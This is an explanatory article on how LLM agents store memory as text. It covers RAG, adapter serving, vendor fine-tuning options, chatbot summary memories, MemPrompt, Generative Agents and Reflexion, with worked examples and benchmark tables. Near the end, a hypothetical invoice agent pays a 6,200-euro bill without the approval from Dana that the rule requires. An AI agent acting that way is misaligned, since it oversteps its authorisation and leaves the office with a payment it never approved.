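In both RAG and GPT-3, the model read text that people had supplied. RAG retrieved passages from Wikipedia, which Lewis and colleagues had split up and indexed, and never added any of its own. With GPT-3, the researchers chose what went into each input. Of the three memory operations, RAG had a trained method for retrieval but none for writing or revising.

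The Neural Turing Machine learned from its errors what to store. RAG's training adjusted only how it searched and answered, and GPT-3's pretraining gave no direct guidance on what to store. Brown and colleagues note that the pretraining objective treats every token as equally important and "lacks a notion of what is most important to predict". They were discussing prediction, but the objective also doesn't single out the sentence about Dana as more useful to keep than one about parking.

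Revising stored text also looked difficult, because the model has to notice when a new sentence conflicts with an old one. GPT-3 did poorly on several tasks that involve comparing two sentences. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in both, it scored 49.4 percent even with examples, no better than guessing.

Instruction tuning came closest to teaching these models to write notes. About 4 percent of the customer prompts in one of InstructGPT's training sets asked for summaries, and about 2 percent asked the model to extract information from a text. A developer could therefore ask for a summary of a conversation and save it. But the contractors ranked each response as an answer to its own prompt, so the training could not directly reward a summary for including details needed in a later conversation. The developer still had to decide when to ask for notes and what they should cover.

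## 2020–2023: one set of frozen weights behind an API

A developer who built on GPT-3 had little choice but to store memories as text. OpenAI did not publish the model's weights. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which it described as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface (OpenAI, 2020). A customer sent a prompt, and the API returned the text the model predicted would follow.

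### What customers could not reach

API-only access ruled out most of the memory designs researchers had tried. Training a differentiable memory requires access to the network's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Training RAG also required access to BART's weights. A latent memory would have needed a way to save GPT-3's KV cache and reload it. Customers could attach any kind of store to GPT-3, but anything they retrieved from it had to reach the model as text.

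OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the models. The income would pay for its research, it could cut off customers who misused the technology, and the models were so large that only big companies could have run them anyway. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so holding them requires at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs, the processors that run these models. OpenAI made one early exception when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

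Customers could also change the weights indirectly, through fine-tuning. The 2020 announcement offered training on a customer's own examples, and in the forum thread *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, from about 2021, users discussed whether a model could learn by fine-tuning itself as it gathered data. OpenAI opened fine-tuning to all API customers in December 2021 (*Customizing GPT‑3 for your application*). It said that fewer than 100 examples were enough to see a benefit. One customer, the tax service Keeper Tax, added about 500 examples a week, and its accuracy at classifying transactions rose from 85 to 93 percent.

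Keeper Tax used weights as a kind of memory, but one that was slow to update and shared by all its users. The model got better at sorting transactions in general. If an office had told it on Monday about Dana's approval, the rule would not have been added to the weights until someone had turned it into examples and the next training run had taken place.

### Why providers want everyone on the same weights

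A provider has its own reason not to change the weights for each user, because sharing them makes better use of its GPUs. To produce one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, but the calculation for a single user's token is so small that most of the processor sits idle. Providers therefore batch many users' requests and use each weight for all of them at once. Each request has its own KV cache, so users don't see one another's text.

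In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) measured how much processing requests together increases output. With short texts, going from one request to 32 lengthened each step from 11 to 13 milliseconds, so the same hardware produced about 2,460 tokens per second instead of about 91, or 27 times as many. With longer texts, the step went from 17 to 34 milliseconds, which still gives 16 times the output.

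Ordinary batching works only if every request is for exactly the same model. If one office's copy has learned about Dana and another's about a different manager, the GPU needs two sets of weights and has to run each request separately. Notes avoid this problem because they arrive as part of the request, and the weights stay the same for everyone.

### Storage for a million users

A private copy of the model also takes up a lot of space. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes.

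An adapter is far smaller. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the adapted model uses $W+AB$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, the two together contain

$$4096\times 16+16\times 4096=131{,}072$$

numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. Chen and colleagues put a whole adapter at 0.1 to 1 percent of the model's size, which would be 140 megabytes to 1.4 gigabytes here. The table assumes a slightly smaller one and compares it with a note file of about 8,000 characters.

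| Stored for each user | Size | Total for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the model | 140 gigabytes | 140 petabytes |
| Adapter | 100 megabytes | 100 terabytes |
| Note file | 8 kilobytes | 8 gigabytes |

All the note files together would take up about a seventeenth of the space of one copy of the model. Storage needs rule out a full copy for each user, but not an adapter. A hundred-megabyte adapter takes up roughly as much space as a few dozen phone photos, and online services routinely store more than that for each customer.

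### Paying to read the notes again

Text is cheap to store but costs money every time the model reads it. The 8-kilobyte file is about 2,000 tokens, at the usual rate of about four characters per token in English. LLM Reference's *Claude 3 Haiku on AWS Bedrock* lists the model at $0.25 per million input tokens in May 2026. If a user's agent makes 50 calls a day and includes the whole file each time, the notes cost 2.5 cents a day. For a million users, that is $25,000 a day. Claude 3 Haiku is an old and inexpensive model, so a newer one would probably cost more.

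Prompt caching eliminates most of this cost, because the model can avoid reprocessing notes that are still in the provider's KV cache. LLM Reference lists cached input for Claude 3 Haiku at $0.025 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price, which would reduce the daily total to about $2,500.

That figure is a best case. Providers can also charge for putting text into the cache, and *Claude Fable 5.1*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, distinguishes between cache-write and cache-read rates. If someone uses an agent once a day, the cache will often have expired between uses. When the notes are edited, the model must reprocess everything after the first changed word. Putting stable notes first and Thursday's bill last therefore makes sense, but an agent that keeps revising its notes will save less.

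Training the notes into the weights avoids the repeated reading. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, which announced a service launched in August 2023, reported that early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90 percent this way. Its example training job, three passes over a 100,000-token file, cost $2.40. Running one job of that size for each of a million users would cost $2.4 million, as much as 960 days of reading cached notes at the prices above. With files a tenth as long, training would still cost as much as 96 days of reading. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different companies and years, but few people's notes would stay unchanged for three months.

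Fine-tuning makes more sense for instructions that many users share. CallSphere (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that prompt caching is more economical at low traffic and that a fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku becomes competitive above about 80 requests per second. A large customer-service system might reach that level, but one manager's invoice agent would not.

### Thousands of adapters on one model

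There is an obvious objection to the argument from batching, which is that adapters don't have to break up a batch. The output of an adapted layer for an input $x$ splits into two parts:

$$x(W+AB)=xW+xAB$$

The first part, $xW$, takes nearly all of the computation and is the same calculation for every user, so the GPU can batch it as usual. The small second part differs between users, and in late 2023 two research groups wrote GPU code to compute it efficiently for many adapters at once.

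*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) kept all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copied to the GPU only those that the current batch needed. The researchers compared it with two other systems on a single 80-gigabyte GPU running Llama-7B. The first was vLLM, a popular program for serving models, set up with a separate full copy of the model for each adapter. The second was PEFT, a library that switches between adapters but cannot batch across them. The table shows how many requests per second each system completed.

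| Number of adapters | S-LoRA | vLLM with separate copies | PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not tested |

S-LoRA ran only about 5 percent slower with 2,000 adapters than with five. Once there are enough adapters, the number in use at any moment hardly changes, so most stay in main memory.

Chen and colleagues' system, Punica, did similarly well with a much larger model. On eight GPUs running the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, it produced 441 to 446 tokens per second regardless of how the requests were spread over the adapters. vLLM produced 21 to 25 when the requests were for different adapters and 457 when they all used the plain model. Chen and colleagues report an overall gain of 12 times over existing systems. None of those systems could batch across adapters, so the gain mostly shows the benefit of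 batching. *Compress then Serve* (2024), by other researchers, describes experiments that combined Punica's code with vLLM.

Neither study came close to a million users. Sheng and colleagues tested their largest model with only ten adapters. Main memory limited how many adapters they could store, and their biggest machine had 670 gigabytes, enough for about 6,700 adapters of 100 megabytes each. A million adapters would fill the memory of roughly 150 such machines or have to sit on slower storage, which a large provider could manage. Both studies measured only speed, and Chen and colleagues filled their adapters with random numbers, so neither study shows whether an adapter works well as a memory.

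From late 2023, then, shared serving was a strong argument against private copies of a model but a fairly weak one against private adapters. Training was the larger obstacle to adapters. Each one needs examples and a training run, and another run when the manager raises the limit to 8,000 euros. Weights may also hold such lessons less well than text does. An outside developer can train an adapter only if the provider offers the training.

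### What the main vendors offer in 2026

OpenAI's fine-tuning service grew for a while. The company later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the August 2023 launch. That is perhaps a hundred models per organisation, including trial runs, which suggests that customers were tuning models for tasks rather than for individual users. OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to large companies in 2025, calling it "the tailored option" in a report that Tessl quotes.

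OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access in July, and nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job after 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. The newest models were apparently never part of the service. A reply from before the closure, in the forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), says the public documentation did not list any GPT-5 model as open to fine-tuning.

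OpenAI's notice gives no reason. A customer in another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the company wanted to save money. Tessl links the decision to better general models, which need less fine-tuning.

Anthropic has offered less fine-tuning. CallSphere reports that Anthropic's own API had none as of May 2026. Customers could tune one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from many companies. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability on 1 November 2024. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku and no other Claude model, but the entry was out of date. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that the model moved to "Legacy" status in March, which blocks new fine-tuning jobs, and that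 AWS withdrew it on 10 September from the only region where customers could tune it.

Amazon still offers fine-tuning for its own Nova models, with pricing that fits shared serving. Customers pay the standard per-call rate for a tuned Nova model and do not have to reserve more expensive capacity, according to *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE.

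Google has kept the widest range of tuning options among the three developers of leading closed models. In late 2026, Google Cloud customers can tune Gemini models on example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or rewards. The reward method trains a LoRA adapter. Tuning for the newest models has tended to arrive late, though. In spring 2026 a customer asked, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, what to do about tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models that were due to shut down in June, since no Gemini 3 model could yet replace them. By mid-June, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite as tunable.

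Even Google's service is a poor fit for an agent's memory. Google Cloud recommends it for tasks such as classification and strict output formats, and suggests hundreds to thousands of examples for training on sample answers. It advises customers to start with a good prompt and tune only if that isn't enough. A prompt would be enough for the rule about Dana, so a customer following this advice wouldn't tune the model to store it.

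### Developers who have the weights

Open-weight models remove the access constraint because anyone can download their weights. A developer who runs Llama can train an adapter, save the KV cache or feed vectors straight into the model. Sheng's and Chen's groups both relied on this access. Cloud services also let developers train open models without their own GPUs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) covers Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, so a company can still tune that OpenAI model on Amazon after OpenAI closes its own fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* offers LoRA and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1.

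Researchers have tried other kinds of memory with open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, but it is less clear whether the agents that companies run have changed.

If API access and shared serving were the only reasons for text memory, an office that runs its own 70-billion-weight model for a single agent should be moving away from it. Such an office has full access to the weights and no other users to batch with, and a 100-megabyte adapter would add less than a thousandth to the space its model takes up. Hu and colleagues found that token-level memory is still the most common form, which suggests that most developers have not moved away from text, even though open models have been available for years. But their survey covers published research, and an office that trained an adapter on its own invoices would have little reason to write a paper about it.

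## 2021–2022: chatbots that wrote sentences about past conversations

In 2021, three Facebook researchers set out to build a chatbot that could remember people from one conversation to the next. Facebook had full access to its own models, so they were not limited to text memory. Two of them, Jason Weston and Arthur Szlam, had worked on the memory networks of 2014 and 2015. The team chose to store ordinary sentences and trained a model to write them.

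### Multi-Session Chat

At the time, Facebook's BlenderBot could take in only 128 tokens of a conversation, and chatbots were usually trained on conversations of 2 to 15 messages. For *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) therefore began by collecting longer conversations in a dataset called Multi-Session Chat.

Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, played characters described in a few sentences. Each conversation had up to five sessions. The first came from an existing dataset in which two characters meet. In later sessions, the workers pretended that hours or days had passed, up to a week. A different worker could take over a character between sessions and had to catch up quickly, so other workers summarised what had happened. For each message, they either wrote a line about what was worth remembering or marked that there was nothing to note. They marked 42 percent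 of messages as having nothing to note.

The training set has about 133,000 of these annotations. Xu and colleagues used them to build a system with three parts:

- The summariser reads the conversation and writes a line about any new information in the latest message, or writes nothing.
- The retriever, which works like RAG's, finds the stored summaries that best match the current conversation.
- The reply model, a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion weights, reads the text of those summaries along with the conversation. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the new dataset.

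"Beyond Goldfish Memory" (2021) gives two reasons for storing summaries instead of the dialogue itself: there is less text to search, and the model that writes the reply has less work to do when it reads the retrieved text.

To test the idea, they measured how well the reply model predicted what the human speakers had actually written. The measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)\Big)$$

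where $p(w_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens, so lower is better. The table shows the results on the validation set.

| What the model had from earlier sessions | Opening message of session 2 | All of session 2 | Opening message of session 5 |
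|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.96 | 9.46 | 10.46 |
| The past dialogue | 7.55 | 9.18 | 7.94 |
| Summaries written by people | 6.98 | 9.04 | 7.77 |
| Summaries written by the model | 7.44 | 9.11 | 7.81 |

Earlier sessions mattered most for opening messages, where people tend to return to an old topic. The model's own summaries were only slightly more useful than the dialogue they came from.

Having the summariser take more notes than people had also helped. When Xu and colleagues trained it on all the annotations, it wrote nothing for 62 percent of messages, far more often than the human summarisers did. They then removed most of the "nothing to note" examples from its training data, which reduced the share to 29 percent and improved perplexity at the opening of session 2 from 7.68 to 7.44.

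### Were the summaries better, or just shorter?

The comparison between summaries and dialogue was not quite fair, because the model's input was limited to 1,024 tokens. In session 4, 80 percent of the inputs with past dialogue had to be truncated, while all the summaries fit in full. The summaries may have done better in later sessions partly because they were shorter.

Length can't explain much of the session 2 result, though, because only one session of about 15 short messages came before it, and that would normally fit. The human summaries' advantage over the dialogue also shrank from 0.57 at the opening of session 2 to 0.17 at the opening of session 5, even though the dialogue kept getting longer.

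A likelier explanation is that the workers who wrote the later sessions relied mainly on the human-written summaries to learn what had happened before. A model given the same summaries could therefore predict the writer's next message more easily.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers chat with the models as if in a fifth session and rate them out of five. BlenderBot scored 3.14, a model fine-tuned on the new dataset with up to 1,024 tokens of past dialogue scored 3.47, and three versions with stored summaries scored between 3.62 and 3.68. One of those three versions brought up the other person's topics from earlier sessions in 33.8 percent of its responses, compared with 14.5 percent for BlenderBot.

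These ratings have a similar weakness, since the raters also knew the earlier sessions from summaries. The trial also left out models that searched the past dialogue without summarising it, but their perplexity was measured on the test set. For session openings, BlenderBot had a perplexity of 12.92, compared with 8.03 for the best model that searched past dialogue and 7.87 for the best that searched summaries. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on conversations with several sessions, and summarising added a little more.

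### BlenderBot 2 and 3

Facebook soon gave a public chatbot this kind of memory. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) announced it on 16 July as the first chatbot to combine long-term memory with internet search. According to the project's web page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, the model stores relevant knowledge from a conversation and uses it in later sessions. InfoQ's *Facebook Open-Sources BlenderBot 2.0 Chatbot* (2021) reports that human evaluators found a 55 percent improvement over the first version in its use of previous conversations. The article also says the chatbot's memory could span weeks or months, much longer than the gaps workers had imagined for Multi-Session Chat.

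BlenderBot 3 followed in August 2022, also with long-term memory and internet search. It had as many weights as GPT-3, but the company, by then called Meta, let others download them. Meta still relied on training and planned to improve the chatbot with data from its conversations with the public.

### Rules for outdated sentences

In Multi-Session Chat, a stored line stayed in the memory permanently, so a chatbot that asks about people's health may keep asking about a sore throat that has healed. Bae and colleagues (2022) at the South Korean company Naver worked on this problem in *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations*. They extended a set of Korean conversations between a chatbot and its users about topics such as sleep, meals and family, with imagined gaps of one to two weeks.

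At the end of each session, the system writes sentences summarising what it has learned about the user and compares each one with each stored sentence. A classifier model chooses one of four operations for each pair.

| Operation | Stored sentence | New sentence | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | Goes hiking every weekend | Goes hiking | The stored sentence |
| REPLACE | Couldn't sleep well | Sleeping well after taking sleeping tablets | The new sentence |
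| APPEND | Has a dog | The dog likes carrots | Both |
| DELETE | Had sore throat | Throat is fully recovered | Neither |

REPLACE would have correctly handled the office's raised invoice limit, because the new sentence contradicts the old one. DELETE would suit an office less well, since an accountant may need to know about a problem even after someone has solved it.

The classifier chose the right operation for 84.1 percent of test pairs, close to the 87.5 percent rate at which individual human annotators agreed with the majority label. A version trained only to recognise logical relations between sentences scored 71.5 percent. Recognising logical relations is not enough to tell, for example, that "planning to see a doctor" is no longer useful after "went to the hospital", because the two sentences are consistent.

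Bae and colleagues then compared several kinds of memory. The perplexities below are for session 5 and aren't comparable with those for Multi-Session Chat, because the language and the model differ. The last column shows how strongly people who chatted with the system agreed that it remembered what they had said, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model had from earlier sessions | Perplexity | "Remembered what I said before" |
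|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.22 | 36.4 |
| The past dialogue | 4.67 | not tested |
| All the summary sentences | 4.05 | 50.3 |
| Summary sentences after updating | 3.94 | 56.6 |

Here the model did worse with the past dialogue than with nothing from earlier sessions. The dialogue probably fit in the model's input, since five sessions came to only about 500 words and the model could read 2,048 tokens. Bae and colleagues suspect it contained too many distractions. But the comparison is again biased towards the summaries, because a model that read stored sentences had drafted the chatbot's side of the test conversations.

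The two summary memories differ only in whether they are updated, so comparing them better isolates the effect of updating. Updating made no clear difference at first, and in session 3 people gave slightly higher memory ratings to the chatbot that kept everything. Its ratings were well below the updating chatbot's in sessions 4 and 5, when more of its sentences were out of date.

The method gets slower as the store grows. Each comparison takes about 80 milliseconds on a single GPU. Updating the memory for an average session, with about three stored sentences and three new ones, takes less than a second. With 1,000 stored sentences, the same update would take about four minutes if the GPU made the comparisons one at a time. *Effortless Integration of Memory Management into Open-Domain Conversation Systems* (2023) makes the same objection and instead trains BlenderBot 3 to manage its memory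 along with its other tasks.

Comparing sentences in pairs can also make the store misleading. Bae and colleagues give the example of a user who "got gastroenteritis" and whose doctor "banned alcohol, meat, and flour". If the user recovers, the system removes the sentence about the illness but may keep the one about the ban. A relative who read the store would understand every word but could wrongly conclude that the user must still avoid meat. In another example, "Being with daughter for a while" replaces "Living alone". Once the visit is over, the store no longer shows that the user lives alone.

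Bae and colleagues chose text partly because they expected it to be easier to interpret than vectors. They tested how well the chatbot conversed, but not whether people could find or correct mistakes in its memory.

### MemPrompt: a table of corrections for GPT-3

Xu's and Bae's groups had trained their models both to write memories and to use them. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) designed *MemPrompt* to correct GPT-3's mistakes without the cost and side effects of changing its weights.

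In their main example, a user who wants a synonym asks GPT-3 what word is similar to "good". GPT-3 replies that the homophone of "good" is "wood". (A homophone is a word that sounds the same, so "wood" isn't one either.) Because the reply mentions homophones, the user can see that GPT-3 misunderstood the question, even without knowing the right answer. The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the software saves the question and the correction together as a row in a table.

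Later the user asks what word is similar to "surprised". The software computes an embedding $e(x)$ of the new question $x$ and finds the stored question $x_j$ with the closest embedding. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.9, it attaches that question's correction $f_j$:

$$\text{input}=\begin{cases}p\,\|\,x\,\|\,f_j & \text{if } \cos(e(x),e(x_j))\ge 0.9\\[2pt] p\,\|\,x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

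Here $p$ is a fixed set of worked examples. For questions about words, it has ten, half of which include a correction to show GPT-3 how to use one. With the correction attached, GPT-3 answers that the synonym of "surprised" is "amazed".

Madaan and colleagues tested this on scrambled words, questions about words, and moral judgments about everyday situations. For the word tasks, they also tried adding as many recent corrections as would fit in the input, without searching for a relevant one.

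| Task | GPT-3 alone | Recent corrections | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, homophones and other word questions | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Unscrambling words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Moral judgments, corrected by category | 48.3% | not tested | 60.0% |
| Moral judgments, corrected in free text | 34.4% | not tested | 45.2% |

The percentages in the first two rows show how often GPT-3 identified the task correctly. Madaan and colleagues report that when it did, it almost always gave the right answer. Searching for a relevant correction clearly improved results for word questions but not for scrambled words, although it cut the cost of the input to about a third.

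The users in these tests were simulated. When GPT-3 made a mistake, a program supplied the correct clarification from the dataset, in some runs only half the time. The program's corrections were never vague or wrong, and never contradicted each other. The word questions came from just 15 templates, so one correction per template could in principle cover them all. The 98 percent figure shows that GPT-3 could use a clear, relevant correction, but not how well the method would work in an office where Dana and the manager describe the same rule differently.

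The table had no equivalent of REPLACE or DELETE. Madaan and colleagues acknowledged that a system with many users would have to handle incompatible and malicious corrections. They saw the table as a buffer that would hold corrections for weeks or months until developers could use them to fine-tune the next version of the model.

### From training data to instructions

The three systems divided the work of memory differently.

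| | Writing | Revising | Retrieving | Using the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trained summariser | None | Trained retriever | Fine-tuned reply model |
| Bae and colleagues | Trained summariser | Trained classifier | Trained retriever | Fine-tuned reply model |
| Madaan and colleagues | Users | None | Existing embedding model for word questions | Frozen GPT-3 with examples in its prompt |

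The biggest change is in the last column. Facebook's reply model learned to use past sessions by training on thousands of specially written conversations, while GPT-3 needed ten examples in its prompt to use a correction. A developer could therefore add this kind of memory to GPT-3 without collecting a dataset or accessing the model's weights.

Prompting alone was not enough for the moral judgments with free-text corrections, because two situations could call for the same correction but share hardly any words. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party, for example, are both cases of lying to authority. An existing embedding model often missed such links, and accuracy with it was 38.5 percent. Madaan and colleagues raised accuracy to 45.2 percent by training another model that predicted a correction and then searched the table for the closest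 one.

MemPrompt also left the writing to users. In 2023, Generative Agents and MemGPT used prompts to have the model write its own notes.

*Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) includes a revision prompt that describes Bae and colleagues' four operations in ordinary English and asks a model to carry them out. The prompt needs no labelled pairs, but its definitions of PASS and REPLACE both cover a new sentence that implies the old one. If the store contains "Goes hiking" and the new sentence is "Goes hiking every weekend", PASS would discard the new detail and REPLACE would keep it. The prompt refers the model to worked examples, which may settle such cases. A developer could also fix the definition by editing a line, whereas changing Bae and colleagues' classifier would take new labelled pairs and retraining.

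## 2023: agents that kept written notes on their own experience

Between March and October 2023, six groups described agents that recorded their own experience in text and read it back later. All six tested their designs with OpenAI models and used prompts and ordinary software rather than training a model to write memories. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) counts two of these designs, Generative Agents and Reflexion, among three foundational systems for agent memory.

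### A town of 25 characters

For *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a small simulated town in the style of the game The Sims and used ChatGPT to run its 25 characters. Each character starts with a one-paragraph description. The software then records whatever the character does or notices as a sentence, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries", in a list called the memory stream. Park and colleagues kept everything in natural language so that the language model could reason about it directly.

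The stream soon becomes too long for the context window, and summarising it gave poor results. When someone asked Isabella, who works at the café, what she was passionate about, an answer based on a summary of all her experiences mentioned cleanliness and organisation. The software therefore picks out individual records, using three measures:

- Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of hours in the game since the software last retrieved the record.
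- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that ChatGPT gives each new record. The prompt offers brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the record and the current situation.

The software rescales each measure $v$ so that the lowest value in the memory becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the three together:

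$$\hat v(i)=\frac{v(i)-\min v}{\max v-\min v}, \qquad \text{score}(i)=\hat v_{\text{recency}}(i)+\hat v_{\text{importance}}(i)+\hat v_{\text{relevance}}(i)$$

The highest-scoring records go into the model's input, as many as will fit.

Suppose the office agent has three records in its memory and uses this formula on Thursday, when the bill for 6,200 euros arrives. The importance ratings and similarities below are made up.

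| Record | Hours since retrieval | $0.995^h$ | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled and added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices over 5,000 euros need Dana's approval | 72 | 0.697 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Paid this supplier 300 euros | 2 | 0.990 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 1.00 | 2.00 |
| The car park closes on Friday | 20 | 0.905 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.71 + 0.17 + 0.00 | 0.88 |

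The small payment ranks above the rule. If there were room for only one record, the model would not see that Dana has to approve the bill.

Adding a week-old record about a lunch order, with an importance of 2 and a similarity of 0.10, changes the ranking. The new record scores 0, but its recency of 0.431 becomes the new minimum. This raises the rule's rescaled recency from 0 to 0.48 and its total to 2.18, which puts it ahead of the payment, so the agent now sees the rule. In practice, three or four records would all fit in the prompt, but the same thing can happen near the cut-off in a memory of thousands.

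Park and colleagues weighted the three measures equally and did not vary the formula, so their experiments don't show whether an agent needs all three.

### Reflections and the ablation

With only observations in memory, the agents made some odd choices. When a user asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore had the model write more general conclusions, which they call reflections.

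The software starts a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. It shows ChatGPT the latest 100 records and asks for three broad questions that those records could answer. It then retrieves records for each question and asks for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that support it. One insight was that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification (because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". The software adds this insight to the stream with links to the records it cites, and later reflections can build on it. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

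The links let a reader trace a conclusion back to its evidence, but the model chooses that evidence itself, and no step in the design checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Characters also store their plans. Without a plan, ChatGPT had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

To measure what each kind of record contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two game days. They generated answers with the full memory and with parts of it removed, and asked crowdworkers to write answers in character. Then 100 people watched replays of the characters' lives and ranked the answers by believability. The ratings below come from TrueSkill, which is similar to the Elo system used in chess.

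| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full memory | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

The plain log of observations made the biggest difference, 4.4 points, and reflections added another 3.0. These ratings measure believability, and a character can give a believable answer that is false. Park and colleagues note that the crowdworkers don't represent the best that people could do.

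The memory also supported some coordination. Park and colleagues gave Isabella the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, 12 other characters had heard about it, and five of them came. Running the town for those two days cost thousands of dollars.

### Reflexion: notes on failed attempts

Nothing in the town told a character that it had made a mistake. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built an agent whose notes are entirely about its mistakes. It attempts a task, and an evaluator, which may be a simple rule or another model, gives the attempt a score. If the attempt failed, the language model receives a record of what happened and writes a note on what went wrong. The agent then tries again with the note in its input:

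$$r_t=\mathrm{Evaluate}(\tau_t), \qquad n_t=\mathrm{LLM}(\tau_t,\,r_t,\,M_t), \qquad M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{n_t\}$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the attempt, $r_t$ its score, $n_t$ the note and $M_t$ the notes so far. To save space, the software keeps only the last one to three notes. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the score to adjust the weights, but this method keeps the weights frozen and uses the note to turn a result such as "fail" into written advice.

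In one task from AlfWorld, a set of text games about household chores, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug, and went to desk 2, where it tried and failed to use the lamp. It then wrote in its note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It succeeded on the second attempt. The advice is useful only in that room, so it helps the agent repeat a task more than it helps with a new one.

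The agent completed 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks over 12 rounds. Shinn and colleagues report a gain of 22 percentage points over the same kind of agent without notes. The table shows their main results with GPT-4 on other tests.

| Test | GPT-4 without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 80.1% | 91.0% |
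| MBPP (short Python programs) | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Hard LeetCode problems in Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

There were only 40 LeetCode problems, so accuracy doubled from three solved to six.

Checking the agent's answers was easy in some of these tests. For HotPotQA, the software compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could rise but not fall. The notes did help, since repeated attempts without them solved none of the failed questions. But most agents in practical use don't have correct answers to check against.

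For programs, the model had to write its own tests, which explains the drop on MBPP. Programs that passed all of these tests were still wrong 16.3 percent of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval. The agent submits a program once it passes, so it writes no note about these errors. It does less harm when a correct program fails a test, because the agent may notice that the test is wrong and leave the program alone.

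Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion with parts of the system removed, using 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent, and the full system solved 68 percent. Without written reflection, the system solved 60 percent. Without tests, it solved only 52 percent, because the agent kept changing programs that already worked. A difference of eight points is only four problems, but the drop below GPT-4 alone suggests that keeping notes without a reliable signal of failure can be worse than keeping none.

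This is a serious limit for the office. If the agent pays 6,200 euros without asking Dana and the bank accepts the payment, the agent gets no sign of failure and has no reason to write a note. Even a clear signal may not be enough. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its notes weren't helpful.

Developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an implementation that keeps at most three notes.

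### RecurrentGPT: an LSTM made of paragraphs

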